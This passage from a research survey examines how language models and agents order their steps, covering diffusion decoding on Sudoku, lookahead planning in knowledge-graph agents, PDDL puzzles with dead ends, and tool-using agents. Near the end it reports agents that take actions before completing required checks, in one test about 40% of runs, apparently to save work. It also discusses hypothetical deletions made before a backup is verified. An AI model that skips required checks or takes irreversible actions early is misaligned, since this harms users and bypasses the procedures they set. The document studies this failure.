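The Sudoku experiments use masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps. At each step the model predicts a value for every blank position, and a separate rule decides which prediction to keep. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules. The first picks a position at random. The second picks the position whose most likely value has the highest probability. The third, the margin rule, picks the position with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely values. If a model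 gives a cell 0.50 for a 4 and 0.48 for a 7, the top probability is 0.50, but the margin is only 0.02.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The hard puzzles need trial and error or a technique absent from the training set.

| Model and order (2025) | Parameters | Ordinary puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random | 6 million | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Diffusion, highest probability | 6 million | 18.5 | 9.4 |
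| Diffusion, largest margin | 6 million | 89.5 | 49.9 |
| Next-token, no order taught | 42 million | 9.7 | not given |
| Next-token, solving order taught | 42 million | 87.2 | 32.6 |

With the margin rule, the small diffusion model beat a next-token model seven times its size that was trained on examples in a suitable solving order. Kim and colleagues changed only the order in which the diffusion model filled in its answers, so the model must already have contained the information needed to choose a good order.

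The large advantage of margin over top probability may be particular to that model and dataset. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose diffusion models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion. The two rules scored within about a point of each other, and both were still much better than filling cells from left to right. LLaDA got 38% of cells right with the margin rule and 22% from left to right, while Dream got 72% and 49%.

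### Why certainty tracks dependency in Sudoku

A 4-by-4 Sudoku shows why the easiest cell is often the right one to fill next. Each row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4 once. Dots and letters mark blank cells:

```
1 A | B 4
. . | 1 C
----+----
. . | . .
. 3 | . .
```

A solver that checks only a cell's own row, column and box has these options:

| Cell | At the start | After filling A | After filling B |
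|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | filled | filled |
| B | 2 or 3 | 3 | filled |
| C | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

Cell A is certain because the cells that constrain it are already known. Filling A makes B certain, and filling B makes C certain. Always filling the most certain cell next therefore gives the order A, B, C, which is also the order of dependency.

Berrayana and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. In 120 puzzles of this size, they revealed the seven cells that share a row, column or box with a target cell. LLaDA then got the target wrong 1.0% of the time and Dream never did. When they revealed seven unrelated cells instead, LLaDA's error rate was 60.2% and Dream's was 19.6%. The improvement therefore came mainly from seeing relevant cells, not just from seeing more of the grid.

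They also worked out when a choice is safe from one more piece of information. Let $m$ be a cell's margin, and let $\mu$ be the largest change in the model's prediction for that cell when any one other blank is revealed. They measure the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The top choice cannot change if

$$m > \sqrt{2\mu}.$$

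If $\mu$ is 0.02, for example, a margin above 0.2 is enough. Calculating $\mu$ requires the solution, so the formula is useful for analysing choices but not for making them.

When Dream filled full-size puzzles by the margin rule, 63% of its choices met this condition, and 24% would have changed if one other cell had been revealed. Those unstable choices were right only 7.5% of the time, compared with 77% for choices that met the condition. With left-to-right filling, 40% of choices were unstable. Certainty is therefore a useful but imperfect sign that a cell is ready to be filled.

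### When a step is easy for the wrong reason

Addition shows how a digit can seem certain and still be wrong. The answer to 2443 + 1555 starts with 3, but the answer to 2446 + 1555 starts with 4, because a carry from the last column passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The first digit therefore depends on the last column, although the digits directly above it suggest 3 in both cases.

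Long chains of this kind are rare. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so looking at just three columns to the right is enough to determine the carry 99.9% of the time. A model can learn this shortcut, get almost every ordinary sum right, and remain confident when the shortcut fails.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) found this in LLaDA. On 200 sums with a chain of 28 such columns, the model got 183 right when it filled in the digit it was most confident about first, and all 200 right when it worked from the last digit to the first. Of the 17 failures, 15 had a wrong digit at the head of the chain. The model gave those wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 while about half of the chain was still blank.

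In a small model trained to match the easiest-first order, the error rate on chains of at least 28 columns rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. Kim and No found 751 cases in which this model filled the digit at the head of a chain before any digit in the chain. Every time, it guessed the incoming carry from that column's own digits, which don't affect it. The predicted digit was right in the 441 cases where the guess happened to be correct and wrong in the other 310.

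Easiest-first order did better in some tests and worse in others. In mazes with corridors of 60 cells or more, it solved 93%, while an order that starts by eliminating dead ends solved all of them. With corridors of at least 20 to 30 cells, easiest-first was about four points better. On Sudoku, it got 63% of blank cells right, compared with 58% for two orders taken from a conventional solver.

In a cruder example from ordinary text, the easiest token to place is often the marker that ends the answer. Berrayana and colleagues describe models that fill the end of the available space with these markers, leaving too little room for the working. Delaying the markers raised Dream's score on school maths problems from 38% to 81%, and LLaDA's from 50% to 64%. LLaDA scored higher still, 77%, when it wrote from left to right. *CORD* (2026) likewise notes that the margin rule helps much less with reasoning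 in natural language than with Sudoku.

Ease is therefore a good guide to order when a step has become easy because the things it depends on are settled, but a bad one when the step is easy because its wording or pattern is familiar. A high probability alone can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

Choosing by dependency isn't simple either. Berrayana and colleagues tested a rule that uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens, to find positions whose dependencies are already filled. Attention tends to favour nearby tokens, so the rule mostly filled positions from left to right, even in Sudoku. Similarly, models in the recipe tests seemed to treat written order as a sign of dependency.

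### How far this carries over to agents

The path-star experiment tests what a model learns from demonstrations, so its results show little about whether a current agent can solve the puzzle. Nagarajan's *FAQ* acknowledges that current models can solve it, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) or writing out intermediate steps can help. The striking failure also requires paths that never branch, whereas language does branch.

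The same weakness could still affect an agent trained on logs of successful work. If every log shows a verified backup before the deletion, the model can easily predict the deletion but may learn little about why someone verified the backup. These experiments did not test this.

The Sudoku results are closer to an agent's situation in one respect, because the model can choose what to do next. But it chooses which position in a text to fill, not which command to run, and the puzzle gives it all the constraints. An agent deciding whether to delete a file may first have to check whether a backup exists. LLaDA's mistakes on addition problems suggest that confident shortcuts are not limited to tiny models, though even LLaDA is small by current standards.

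In most of these tests, a position also cannot be changed once filled, much like an irreversible action. Some newer diffusion models can revise their choices, but Kim and No found that most revision methods they tried did not reliably correct the carry errors. The model often assigned high confidence to the wrong digit, so confidence scores were a poor way to find the errors.

Researchers could adapt the Sudoku test to agents by changing one fact and measuring how much the ease of an action changes. For example, they could show a model two logs that differ only in whether the backup passed its check, then compare the probability of the delete command. If the probability barely changes, the command is easy because it is familiar, and its ease is no evidence that the deletion is safe.

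## Choosing each step by how good it looks: the myopic trap experiments

Filling in the most certain Sudoku cell works well because that certainty mostly comes from the cells that matter. An agent choosing its next action seldom has such a reliable signal. It may rate an action highly because the action looks relevant, then find out only several steps later that it led nowhere. In January 2026, experiments with a planning method called FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation) measured how often agents make this mistake and whether simulating the future prevents it.

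### Greedy choice, beam search and lookahead

Suppose an agent in state $s$ gives each available action $a$ a local score $u(s,a)$, which reflects how good the action looks at that moment. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest score:

$$a_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_{a} u(s,a).$$

In ease-first order the score is ease, but it can also be relevance or expected progress.

Beam search applies the same idea to several partial plans at once. It ranks them by the sum of their local scores and keeps only the best few (eight in these experiments). Lookahead instead simulates each candidate action, follows it for a fixed number of steps (two here), and compares the totals before the agent acts.

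### How to build a trap

The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of named links between people, places and things. For example, to answer "In which other films did Darth Vader's voice actor appear?", the agent starts at Darth Vader, follows one link to James Earl Jones, and then follows another to Jones's films. A link from Darth Vader to the *Star Wars* films might score higher at first because the question asks about films, but it makes the route longer.

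The questions came from three public collections. Most WebQSP questions require following one or two links, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) questions typically require two to four. GrailQA questions vary in the number of links and test more complex combinations. The developers gave the agent part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure. Much of the diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

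In these experiments, a first action counted as a myopic trap if it ranked among the top actions by local score but left the agent much worse off than some alternative would have, either because the agent could no longer reach the answer or because the route to it became much longer. Each question also had to offer at least one first action that was not a trap and still led to the answer.

| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead, two steps | FLARE |
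|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap first (%) | 55.6 | 71.9 | 23.6 | 17.8 |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error (%) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 29.7 |

These are averages over the three collections. An error is a step that takes the agent off every shortest route to the answer. The greedy agent usually made its first error within two steps and almost never recovered from it.

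Beam search took traps even more often than greedy choice did. A trap can lead to several more links that look relevant, and beam search adds up their scores. The reason lookahead did so much better is less clear, since the developers' formula for it also adds up scores along a sequence. One difference is that lookahead tries every first action, while beam search can drop the right one early.

The trap rates, including the 55.6%, probably come from questions chosen because they contain a trap, so they shouldn't be read as rates across all questions. On WebQSP, the greedy agent took a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. If those rates held for every question, it could answer at most about 51% correctly, but its lowest accuracy on WebQSP was 73.8%. Models can also answer some questions from memory. With plain prompting and no graph, they answered 63.3% of WebQSP questions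 and 37.6% of CWQ questions correctly.

A trap also has a high local score by definition, so any agent that follows that score will take traps fairly often. The drop from 55.6% to 23.6% when the agent looks two steps ahead is more informative.

### What the proofs establish

The developers also prove that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Write $R^*$ for the total reward of the best plan and $R_{\text{greedy}}$ for that of the greedy policy. For any task length of at least two steps and any number $M > 0$, there is a task in which

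$$R^* - R_{\text{greedy}} \ge M.$$

Two actions are enough to prove it:

| First action | Local score | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After either action, the agent has only one possible move, so the first choice determines the total reward. The greedy policy takes a and gets 0, while b would have earned 10. Replacing the 10 with 1,000, or with any $M$, leaves the local scores unchanged, so the policy still takes a and gets that much less than b would have earned.

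The second proposition extends this to beam search. If the beam keeps $B$ partial plans, a task with $B+1$ attractive but worthless first actions (nine for a beam of eight) will push out the one good action, and beam search can't recover it.

In the third proposition, the agent solves the two-action example by looking one step past the first action. Its simulated totals are $0+0$ for a and $0+10$ for b, so it takes b.

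Lookahead has a similar weakness further out, as a result in the appendix shows. Suppose the policy adds up rewards over the next $k$ steps of a task with $H$ steps, and no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$. In the worst case,

$$R^* - R_k \ge R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof puts each reward one step beyond what the policy can see. In a task of 13 steps with rewards of up to 10, a policy that looks two steps ahead can lose $10 \times \lfloor 12/3 \rfloor = 40$.

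All these proofs assume a misleading local score. If each action's score equalled the best total reward obtainable after taking it, always choosing the highest-scoring action would be optimal. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly noted that next-token prediction can in principle represent a perfect planner. Experiments can measure how often real scores are misleading.

### How FLARE chooses an action

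FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which explores a branching set of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For each decision, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. FLARE simulates 16 futures, each up to three steps long.
3. A language model compares whole futures and scores them. If a new future closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the old score.
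4. FLARE passes each score back to every action on that path. An action's value $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the futures that pass through it.
5. The agent carries out the first action with the highest value, then starts again from the new state.

While simulating, FLARE has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has barely tried. It explores the action with the largest value of

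$$Q(s,a) + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the simulation took that action. Suppose that after ten visits, one action has an average of 0.6 from seven tries and another has 0.5 from three. The formula gives about 1.35 for the first and 1.56 for the second, so FLARE tries the second next, even though its average is lower.

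The fifth step matters because simulations can be wrong. An agent that commits to a whole plan carries an early mistake through to the end, whereas FLARE can change course after every action. It still can't undo an action, so avoiding a mistaken deletion depends on the simulations made beforehand.

### The gains, and what they cost

The next table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The averages cover four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, each tested in two existing systems for traversing knowledge graphs. The Llama columns use one of these systems, Think-on-Graph.

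| Policy | CWQ, Llama 8B | WebQSP, Llama 8B | CWQ, average | WebQSP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.9 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 78.2 |
| Beam search | 51.3 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 81.8 |
| Lookahead, two steps | 52.7 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| FLARE | 58.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 89.9 |

FLARE scored highest in all 24 combinations of model, system and question collection. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons. Two-step lookahead beat beam search in 20 of the 24 combinations and lost narrowly in the other four.

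According to FLARE's developers, greedy accuracy collapses as questions need longer routes, and beam search only delays the drop. FLARE's average gain over greedy choice was about 12 points on both CWQ and WebQSP. If long routes were the main reason for its advantage, the gain should have been larger on CWQ, where questions need longer routes. FLARE also removed a smaller share of the greedy agent's errors on CWQ (30%) than on WebQSP (54%). Some of the benefit may therefore come from more careful scoring in general, which would help on short questions too.

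FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question with Llama 3.1 8B. Without the limit on candidate actions, it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. Giving the greedy policy more tokens hardly improved it.

They also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions lead to dead ends. With GPT-4o-mini, ReAct completed 61.3% of 200 tasks, ReAct with beam search 66.7%, and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%, a difference of less than one task from FLARE. This fits poorly with the developers' conclusion that staying coherent over long tasks requires an explicit planning mechanism, since training seems to have achieved almost the same result without a search tree.

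### From choosing a route to ordering steps

An agent in a knowledge graph chooses which route to take, while an agent moving data may take the right steps in the wrong order. These problems overlap when an early step, such as deleting the only copy of a file, removes a later option. The proofs cover that case because they apply to any misleading local score, including ease.

The experiments provide much less evidence about ease itself. Following one link takes about as much work as following another, so ease of completion hardly varies. The local score rates how useful a link seems, and the developers did not compare it with the probability of the link's text. The two can differ, for example when an unusual link looks highly relevant. The trap results show that agents can choose badly when they judge actions one at a time, whether or not those actions are easy.

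Lookahead also needs a good prediction of what each action will do. The agent in the knowledge graph could simulate with the real links, but an agent about to delete a file may not know whether the copy is sound. In the hypothetical data-moving job, copies fail silently 2% of the time. If an agent simulates 16 futures at that rate, there is a 72% chance that none of them contains a bad copy, in which case deletion will look safe. Checking the copy would be far more useful than simulating more futures, but the agent has to include checking among its candidate actions.

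Access to a simulator may not be enough either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents used a simulator poorly when they could call it as a tool.

### Search does not always help

Other researchers have had mixed results with search. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested Tree of Thoughts, a beam search over partial plans in which the model scores each one from 0 to 10. A program checked every plan against formal rules. Compared with asking for a plan directly, Tree of Thoughts lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 42.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45% to 35%. Only the weakest of the four models improved. Across the models, the search used about 22 times as many tokens. With 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences in success rate was statistically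 significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the results showed no sign of the gains that beam search brought in the knowledge graphs.

When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the models act one step at a time, GPT-4o with ReAct solved 40% of the tasks, although it could have written a full plan first and followed it. They suspect that agents commit to actions too confidently before they have a complete plan. Committing to one action at a time can't be the whole problem, because FLARE does that too. The ReAct agents, however, had no separate simulation of what would follow each action.

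The quality of the scores may matter more than the amount of search. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), beam search over subgoals did no better than following a single path unless the prompt included an explicit rule about the missing steps. On a set of text adventure games, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.5% with beam search and 27.0% with a greedy search that used a similar amount of computation. *SGG-ReflAct* attributes this to how the system scored candidates, because plausible-sounding subgoals often did not match actions the agent could take.

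Tree search can still help newer models. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) uses results from one simulated path to inform choices on others. On a planning benchmark whose constraints apply to the whole solution, it beat the strongest alternative by 2.3 to 7.3 percentage points for each of three models. Qwen3.6-27B with HyperMCTS outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting on the shopping tasks.

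### Can a model look ahead in its own text?

A reasoning model could plan without an outside search program by writing out the consequences of each action before choosing one. There is good evidence that such reasoning helps with planning. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), which tests planning under constraints in Bangla, turning on thinking raised a 27-billion-parameter model's share of correct plans from 19.5% to 76.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the expected answer on 98.7% of the questions. However, these models only had to give an answer and were not bound by actions they had already taken.

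A model can also write about future moves without using them to choose its next one. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They extracted the moves that 14 models considered in 9,696 reasoning texts, then compared two ways of predicting the final choice. The first scored the board right after each candidate move, while the second passed values back from the deepest positions the model had written about, much as FLARE does.

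The short-sighted version predicted the choices better for every model it could be fitted to. When only one version predicted a choice correctly, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the deeper one 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite in people playing the same game.

Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of the reasoning and let three of the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision still changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper paragraphs too lowered this rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The deeper analysis seems to have had little influence, though a paragraph about the immediate move could also contain a conclusion the model had reached by looking further ahead.

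Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring deep simulations may be sensible if they are often wrong. Their results come from one game, and the models that considered more candidate moves won more often. But the results suggest a risk that when an agent writes "if I delete this, I can't restore it" in its reasoning, the sentence won't affect what it does next.

Late-2026 models show a similar gap between noticing and acting over longer periods. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. If a delivery fell short, some customers ordered less in later weeks. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per run. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model, $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795.

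Bansal and colleagues analyzed nine of the models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model had written down a demand forecast. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. In 69 of 323 runs with customers who reacted to shortages, the model connected falling orders with its own missed deliveries. It protected all its customers within three days of writing this down in only 12 of those 69 runs.

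Ease of completion is a poor explanation for the small orders, because ordering 60 cases of broccoli takes the same command as ordering 40. The models may have been trying to save their limited cash. But when Bansal and colleagues replayed runs of two models with the larger orders that the models' own notes had called for, the business ended up better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

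## Formal planning puzzles, including some where a wrong move cannot be undone

Formal planning tasks are easier to mark than the wholesaler simulation, where a poor profit does not show which decision caused it. In a formal task, a program can check every step of a plan against written rules, and one step taken too early makes the whole plan fail. By early 2026, the best language models solved about as many of these tasks as the best conventional planning programs, so they can order steps, at least when the rules state every dependency. In some puzzles, though, they still often make a move they cannot undo.

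### How a program checks a plan

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A cut-down version of the data-moving job might have three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The original exists | A copy exists |
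| Check | A copy exists | The copy is checked |
| Delete | The original exists; the copy is checked | The old disk is free; the original is gone |

At the start, only the original exists. The goal is to have a copy and a free disk.

A validator is a program that follows a plan from the starting state $s_0$ and updates the facts after each action. It accepts the plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for a set of goal facts $G$ if, at every step $i$,

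$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{Result}(s_{i-1}, a_i),$$

and $G \subseteq s_n$ at the end. "Copy, check, delete" passes. "Copy, delete, check" fails at the second step, even though it would end with a copy and a free disk.

### The early record

Models were poor at these tasks until recently. In 2024, Hirsch and colleagues gave seven models a state and two goals and asked which goal had to come first. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86% on a map of locked doors, where some doors lie behind others, and 58% on block towers, where the wrong order only causes extra work.

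They also tested judgments of ease by asking which of two goals would take fewer actions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 52% and 54% in two transport domains, hardly better than guessing, while Llama 3 70B scored 60% and 80%. An agent that can't tell which task is quickest can't reliably do it first. GPT-4 Turbo was better at recognising strict dependencies than differences in effort.

A planner can find out what a plan needs by working back from the goal. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) found in *Thinking Forward and Backward* that GPT-4o did this badly on small tasks in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The model solved 39.5% of the tasks when it wrote its plans from first step to last and 20.5% when it wrote them from last to first. When the researchers swapped the start and the goal, let the model plan forward through the swapped problem, and had it reverse the result, it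 solved 34.5%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in writing a plan backward rather than in starting from the goal. The researchers suspect that left-to-right generation and biases in the training data cause this difficulty. In the path-star puzzle, by contrast, small models learned the backward version and failed at the forward one.

### New tasks, and names replaced by random strings

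Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) provide the strongest evidence that models can now order steps, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, updated in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist, and had one attempt without tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks, whereas an older, widely used test had at most five.

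Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string. This kept the dependencies the same but removed any clues in the wording about what usually comes first.

| Model or planner | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
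| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, was the best of the three conventional planners here. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much, since each model had one attempt and some scores varied in unexpected ways. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in the delivery domain, Transport, with random names than with the original ones. But every step in its 245 valid plans had its preconditions met, and several of the models' plans ran to more than 200 steps.

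The renaming test helps test whether a model orders steps by ease of generation, following what usually comes next in familiar text. Such a model should do very badly once the familiar words are gone. GPT-4.1 did do very badly, and GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its own. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone and never recognised the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group, so remembering the domain does not explain its success.

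The losses are harder to interpret because random names make the whole task more difficult to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. GPT-5 may have ordered steps by familiarity or lost track of which string meant what.

Results for other recent models are mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in two renamed domains, while GPT-5.4 solved 33% in one and 7% in the other. GPT-5.4 also did badly with ordinary names, averaging 28% over four domains against 77% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. This points to something in the test setup rather than a real inability. The scoring was also looser than VAL's, because GPT-5-mini judged the plans. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by about seven points on average.

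### An easy strategy that still works

In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers from scratch. This plan is easy to work out because the model never has to decide which blocks are already in the right place, but carrying it out can take more moves than necessary. Each block may move twice, so a task with 477 blocks can take up to 954 moves.

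The strategy still respects every dependency. A block leaves its stack only when nothing is on top of it, and it joins a tower only once the block below is in place. An agent can therefore prefer easy plans without taking steps too early.

It works because the arm can always start again safely from the table and build any tower. The equivalent in the data-moving job would be to back up everything before changing anything. Some puzzles have no safe state to start again from.

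### Which domains have dead ends

Corrêa and colleagues do not sort their domains by whether a player can undo a move, and their short descriptions mention such a limit only for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Under the standard competition rules, however, five of the eight domains can have dead ends. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), for example, places Rovers among the domains that have them. Sorting the published scores this way gives the following picture, with 45 tasks per domain:

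| Domain | What a wrong move can spoil | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | The worker can't walk back for a spanner, and each spanner works once | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | Gluten-free bread may run out if the cook uses it in ordinary sandwiches | 44 | 38 | 23 |
| Floortile | Robots can't cross or repaint a painted tile | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Rovers | Each soil or rock sample is available only once | 16 | 14 | 31 |
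| Sokoban | A box in a corner stays there | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic (lifts) | Nothing permanent | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | Nothing permanent | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Transport | Nothing permanent | 30 | 27 | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of the tasks in the five domains with dead ends and 74% in the other three. Scorpion Maidu's scores fell further, from 79% without dead ends to 56% with them, so the drop may not reflect a weakness specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the domains with dead ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 145 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 127. Scores within that group range from 15 to 45, so dead ends alone can't explain the failures.

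In Spanner, the most informative case, a worker follows a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners along the way to tighten the nuts there. Walking straight to the gate is quickest, but a worker who arrives with too few spanners cannot go back for more and can never finish. The models avoided this mistake in all 45 tasks.

Some conventional planners are more prone to it because they guide their search with an estimate that leaves out whatever an action uses up or makes false. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) calls a dead end "unrecognized" if the goal still appears reachable from there under such an estimate. In Spanner, the estimate leaves out that a spanner works only once, so one spanner seems enough for every nut and collecting more seems unnecessary. That is probably why LAMA, which uses an estimate of this kind, solved only 15 of the 45 tasks. LAMA's mistake resembles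 ease-first ordering more closely than anything the best models did in Spanner.

Picking up every spanner on the way avoids the trap in Spanner. Sokoban has no rule that simple, because a push can block another box many moves later. The low Sokoban scores may also have other causes. The tasks had up to 78 boxes, and Scorpion Maidu failed half of them too. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses long corridors with almost nothing to order, traces most errors to miscounting. A count of solved tasks doesn't show whether a failed plan reached a dead end or included an illegal move.

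### Checking the board after every push

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 225 Sokoban puzzles with one to three boxes each. They used a solver to check after every push whether the puzzle could still be solved. A model made up to three moves at a time and saw the new board before continuing. It stopped when it solved the puzzle, reached a dead end, or ran out of moves or turns.

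GPT-6.1 solved 81% of the puzzles when it saw the boards as images and 85% when it read them as text. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 87% with images and 84% with text. Of the 140 failed attempts, 131 ended in a dead end. In mazes without boxes, where the player can always walk back, the same models succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

On the smaller boards, both models predicted the result of a single move correctly at least 98% of the time, so not knowing the rules is a poor explanation for these failures. But they sometimes failed to predict what a push would make impossible later.

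The figure of 131 out of 140 may overstate the importance of irreversibility. The models had three times as many moves as a reference solution needed, so a model that avoided dead ends would usually finish. The mazes were also shorter, with solutions of at most 17 moves, compared with up to 67 in Sokoban. And only some dead ends are ordering mistakes. Parking one box in a passage before bringing another through it is an ordering mistake, but pushing a box into a corner that is not a goal is wrong whenever it happens.

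Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 8,000 puzzles with correct solutions. Its success rate on text boards fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and the number of attempts that reached a dead end rose from 135 to 159. The trained model also made more moves before looking at the board again. It seems to have learned what solutions look like without learning why each push was safe. The path-star puzzle gave reason for a similar worry about agents trained on logs of successful work.

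### When the nearer goal comes first

None of these puzzles measures ease separately, but a set of Pacman puzzles in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) comes closer. The player has to collect all the food while a ghost chases them. In every puzzle, the player can win only by going for the farther food first. The nearer food is easier because it takes fewer moves to reach, so ease and the correct order conflict by design.

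GPT-5.6 Sol won 16% of the games with two pieces of food and 19% of those with four. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 1% of each. The paper reports only wins, so it doesn't show whether the models went for the nearer food. They may have lost regardless of which food they chose, because they had to read the board from an image and commit to every move in advance. They also won at most 2% of the paper's other Pacman games, which had larger boards and more food.

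The paper's own trained model gives better evidence. Two versions were trained on the same games. One simulated a single plan before acting, and the other simulated two plans and compared them. In games with four pieces of food, the single-plan version won 22% of the time and the comparing version won 54%. In one example, the single-plan version took the nearer food and the ghost caught it, while the comparing version started with the farther food and won. The result supports the finding from the myopic trap experiments that lookahead helps when the most attractive first step is a bad one. However, the comparing version's training examples contrasted a good route with one that headed for nearer food, which gave it an advantage.

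### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

A validator, like the scheduler in Task-Decoupled Planning, enforces only the dependencies that someone has written down. If the preconditions for deletion leave out "the copy is checked", a model that skips the check still receives a full score.

These tasks follow classical planning, where an action always has its stated effects. Copying therefore always produces a good copy, so an agent would even be right to skip the check, which is useful only when copies sometimes fail.

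The 2026 results rule out a general inability to order steps, since a model with that problem could not write long valid plans that use meaningless names. They don't show whether a model would add a necessary check that no rule mentions.

The models in the 360-task test, like those in the Bangla planning test, could discard a bad order while they reasoned. An agent that has already acted may not be able to undo its actions. It also rarely gets a complete list of preconditions. For example, a user who asks for more disk space is unlikely to list everything to check before deleting a file.

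## Tool-using agents: required checks and missing prerequisites

Ordinary software, unlike a validator, often lets an agent take a step whose preconditions haven't been met. For example, a payment tool may send money even if the agent never checked who requested the payment. Several benchmarks therefore score the agent's tool calls as well as the final result.

Agents, including the 2026 models, often fail these tests. In one test, Claude Opus 5 acted before finishing the required checks in about 40% of runs. The checks took more calls than the action, so it may have acted early to save work. But agents also fail because they can't find the relevant rule among many, and sometimes they look for the decisive record, don't get it, and act anyway.

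### The checks before a bank transfer

In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for customer service at a bank, a vehicle licensing office, a library, a health insurer and an online shop. They later enlarged the benchmark and renamed it *SOPBench* (2025), after standard operating procedures. The rules set conditions for each service, and most conditions have a tool that checks them. Some of these tools have conditions of their own, so the actions form a dependency graph.

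A bank transfer has five checks. The rules require the "account exists" check twice, presumably once for each party.

| Action | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Check that the sender's account exists | Nothing |
| Check that the recipient's account exists | Nothing |
| Log the sender in | Nothing |
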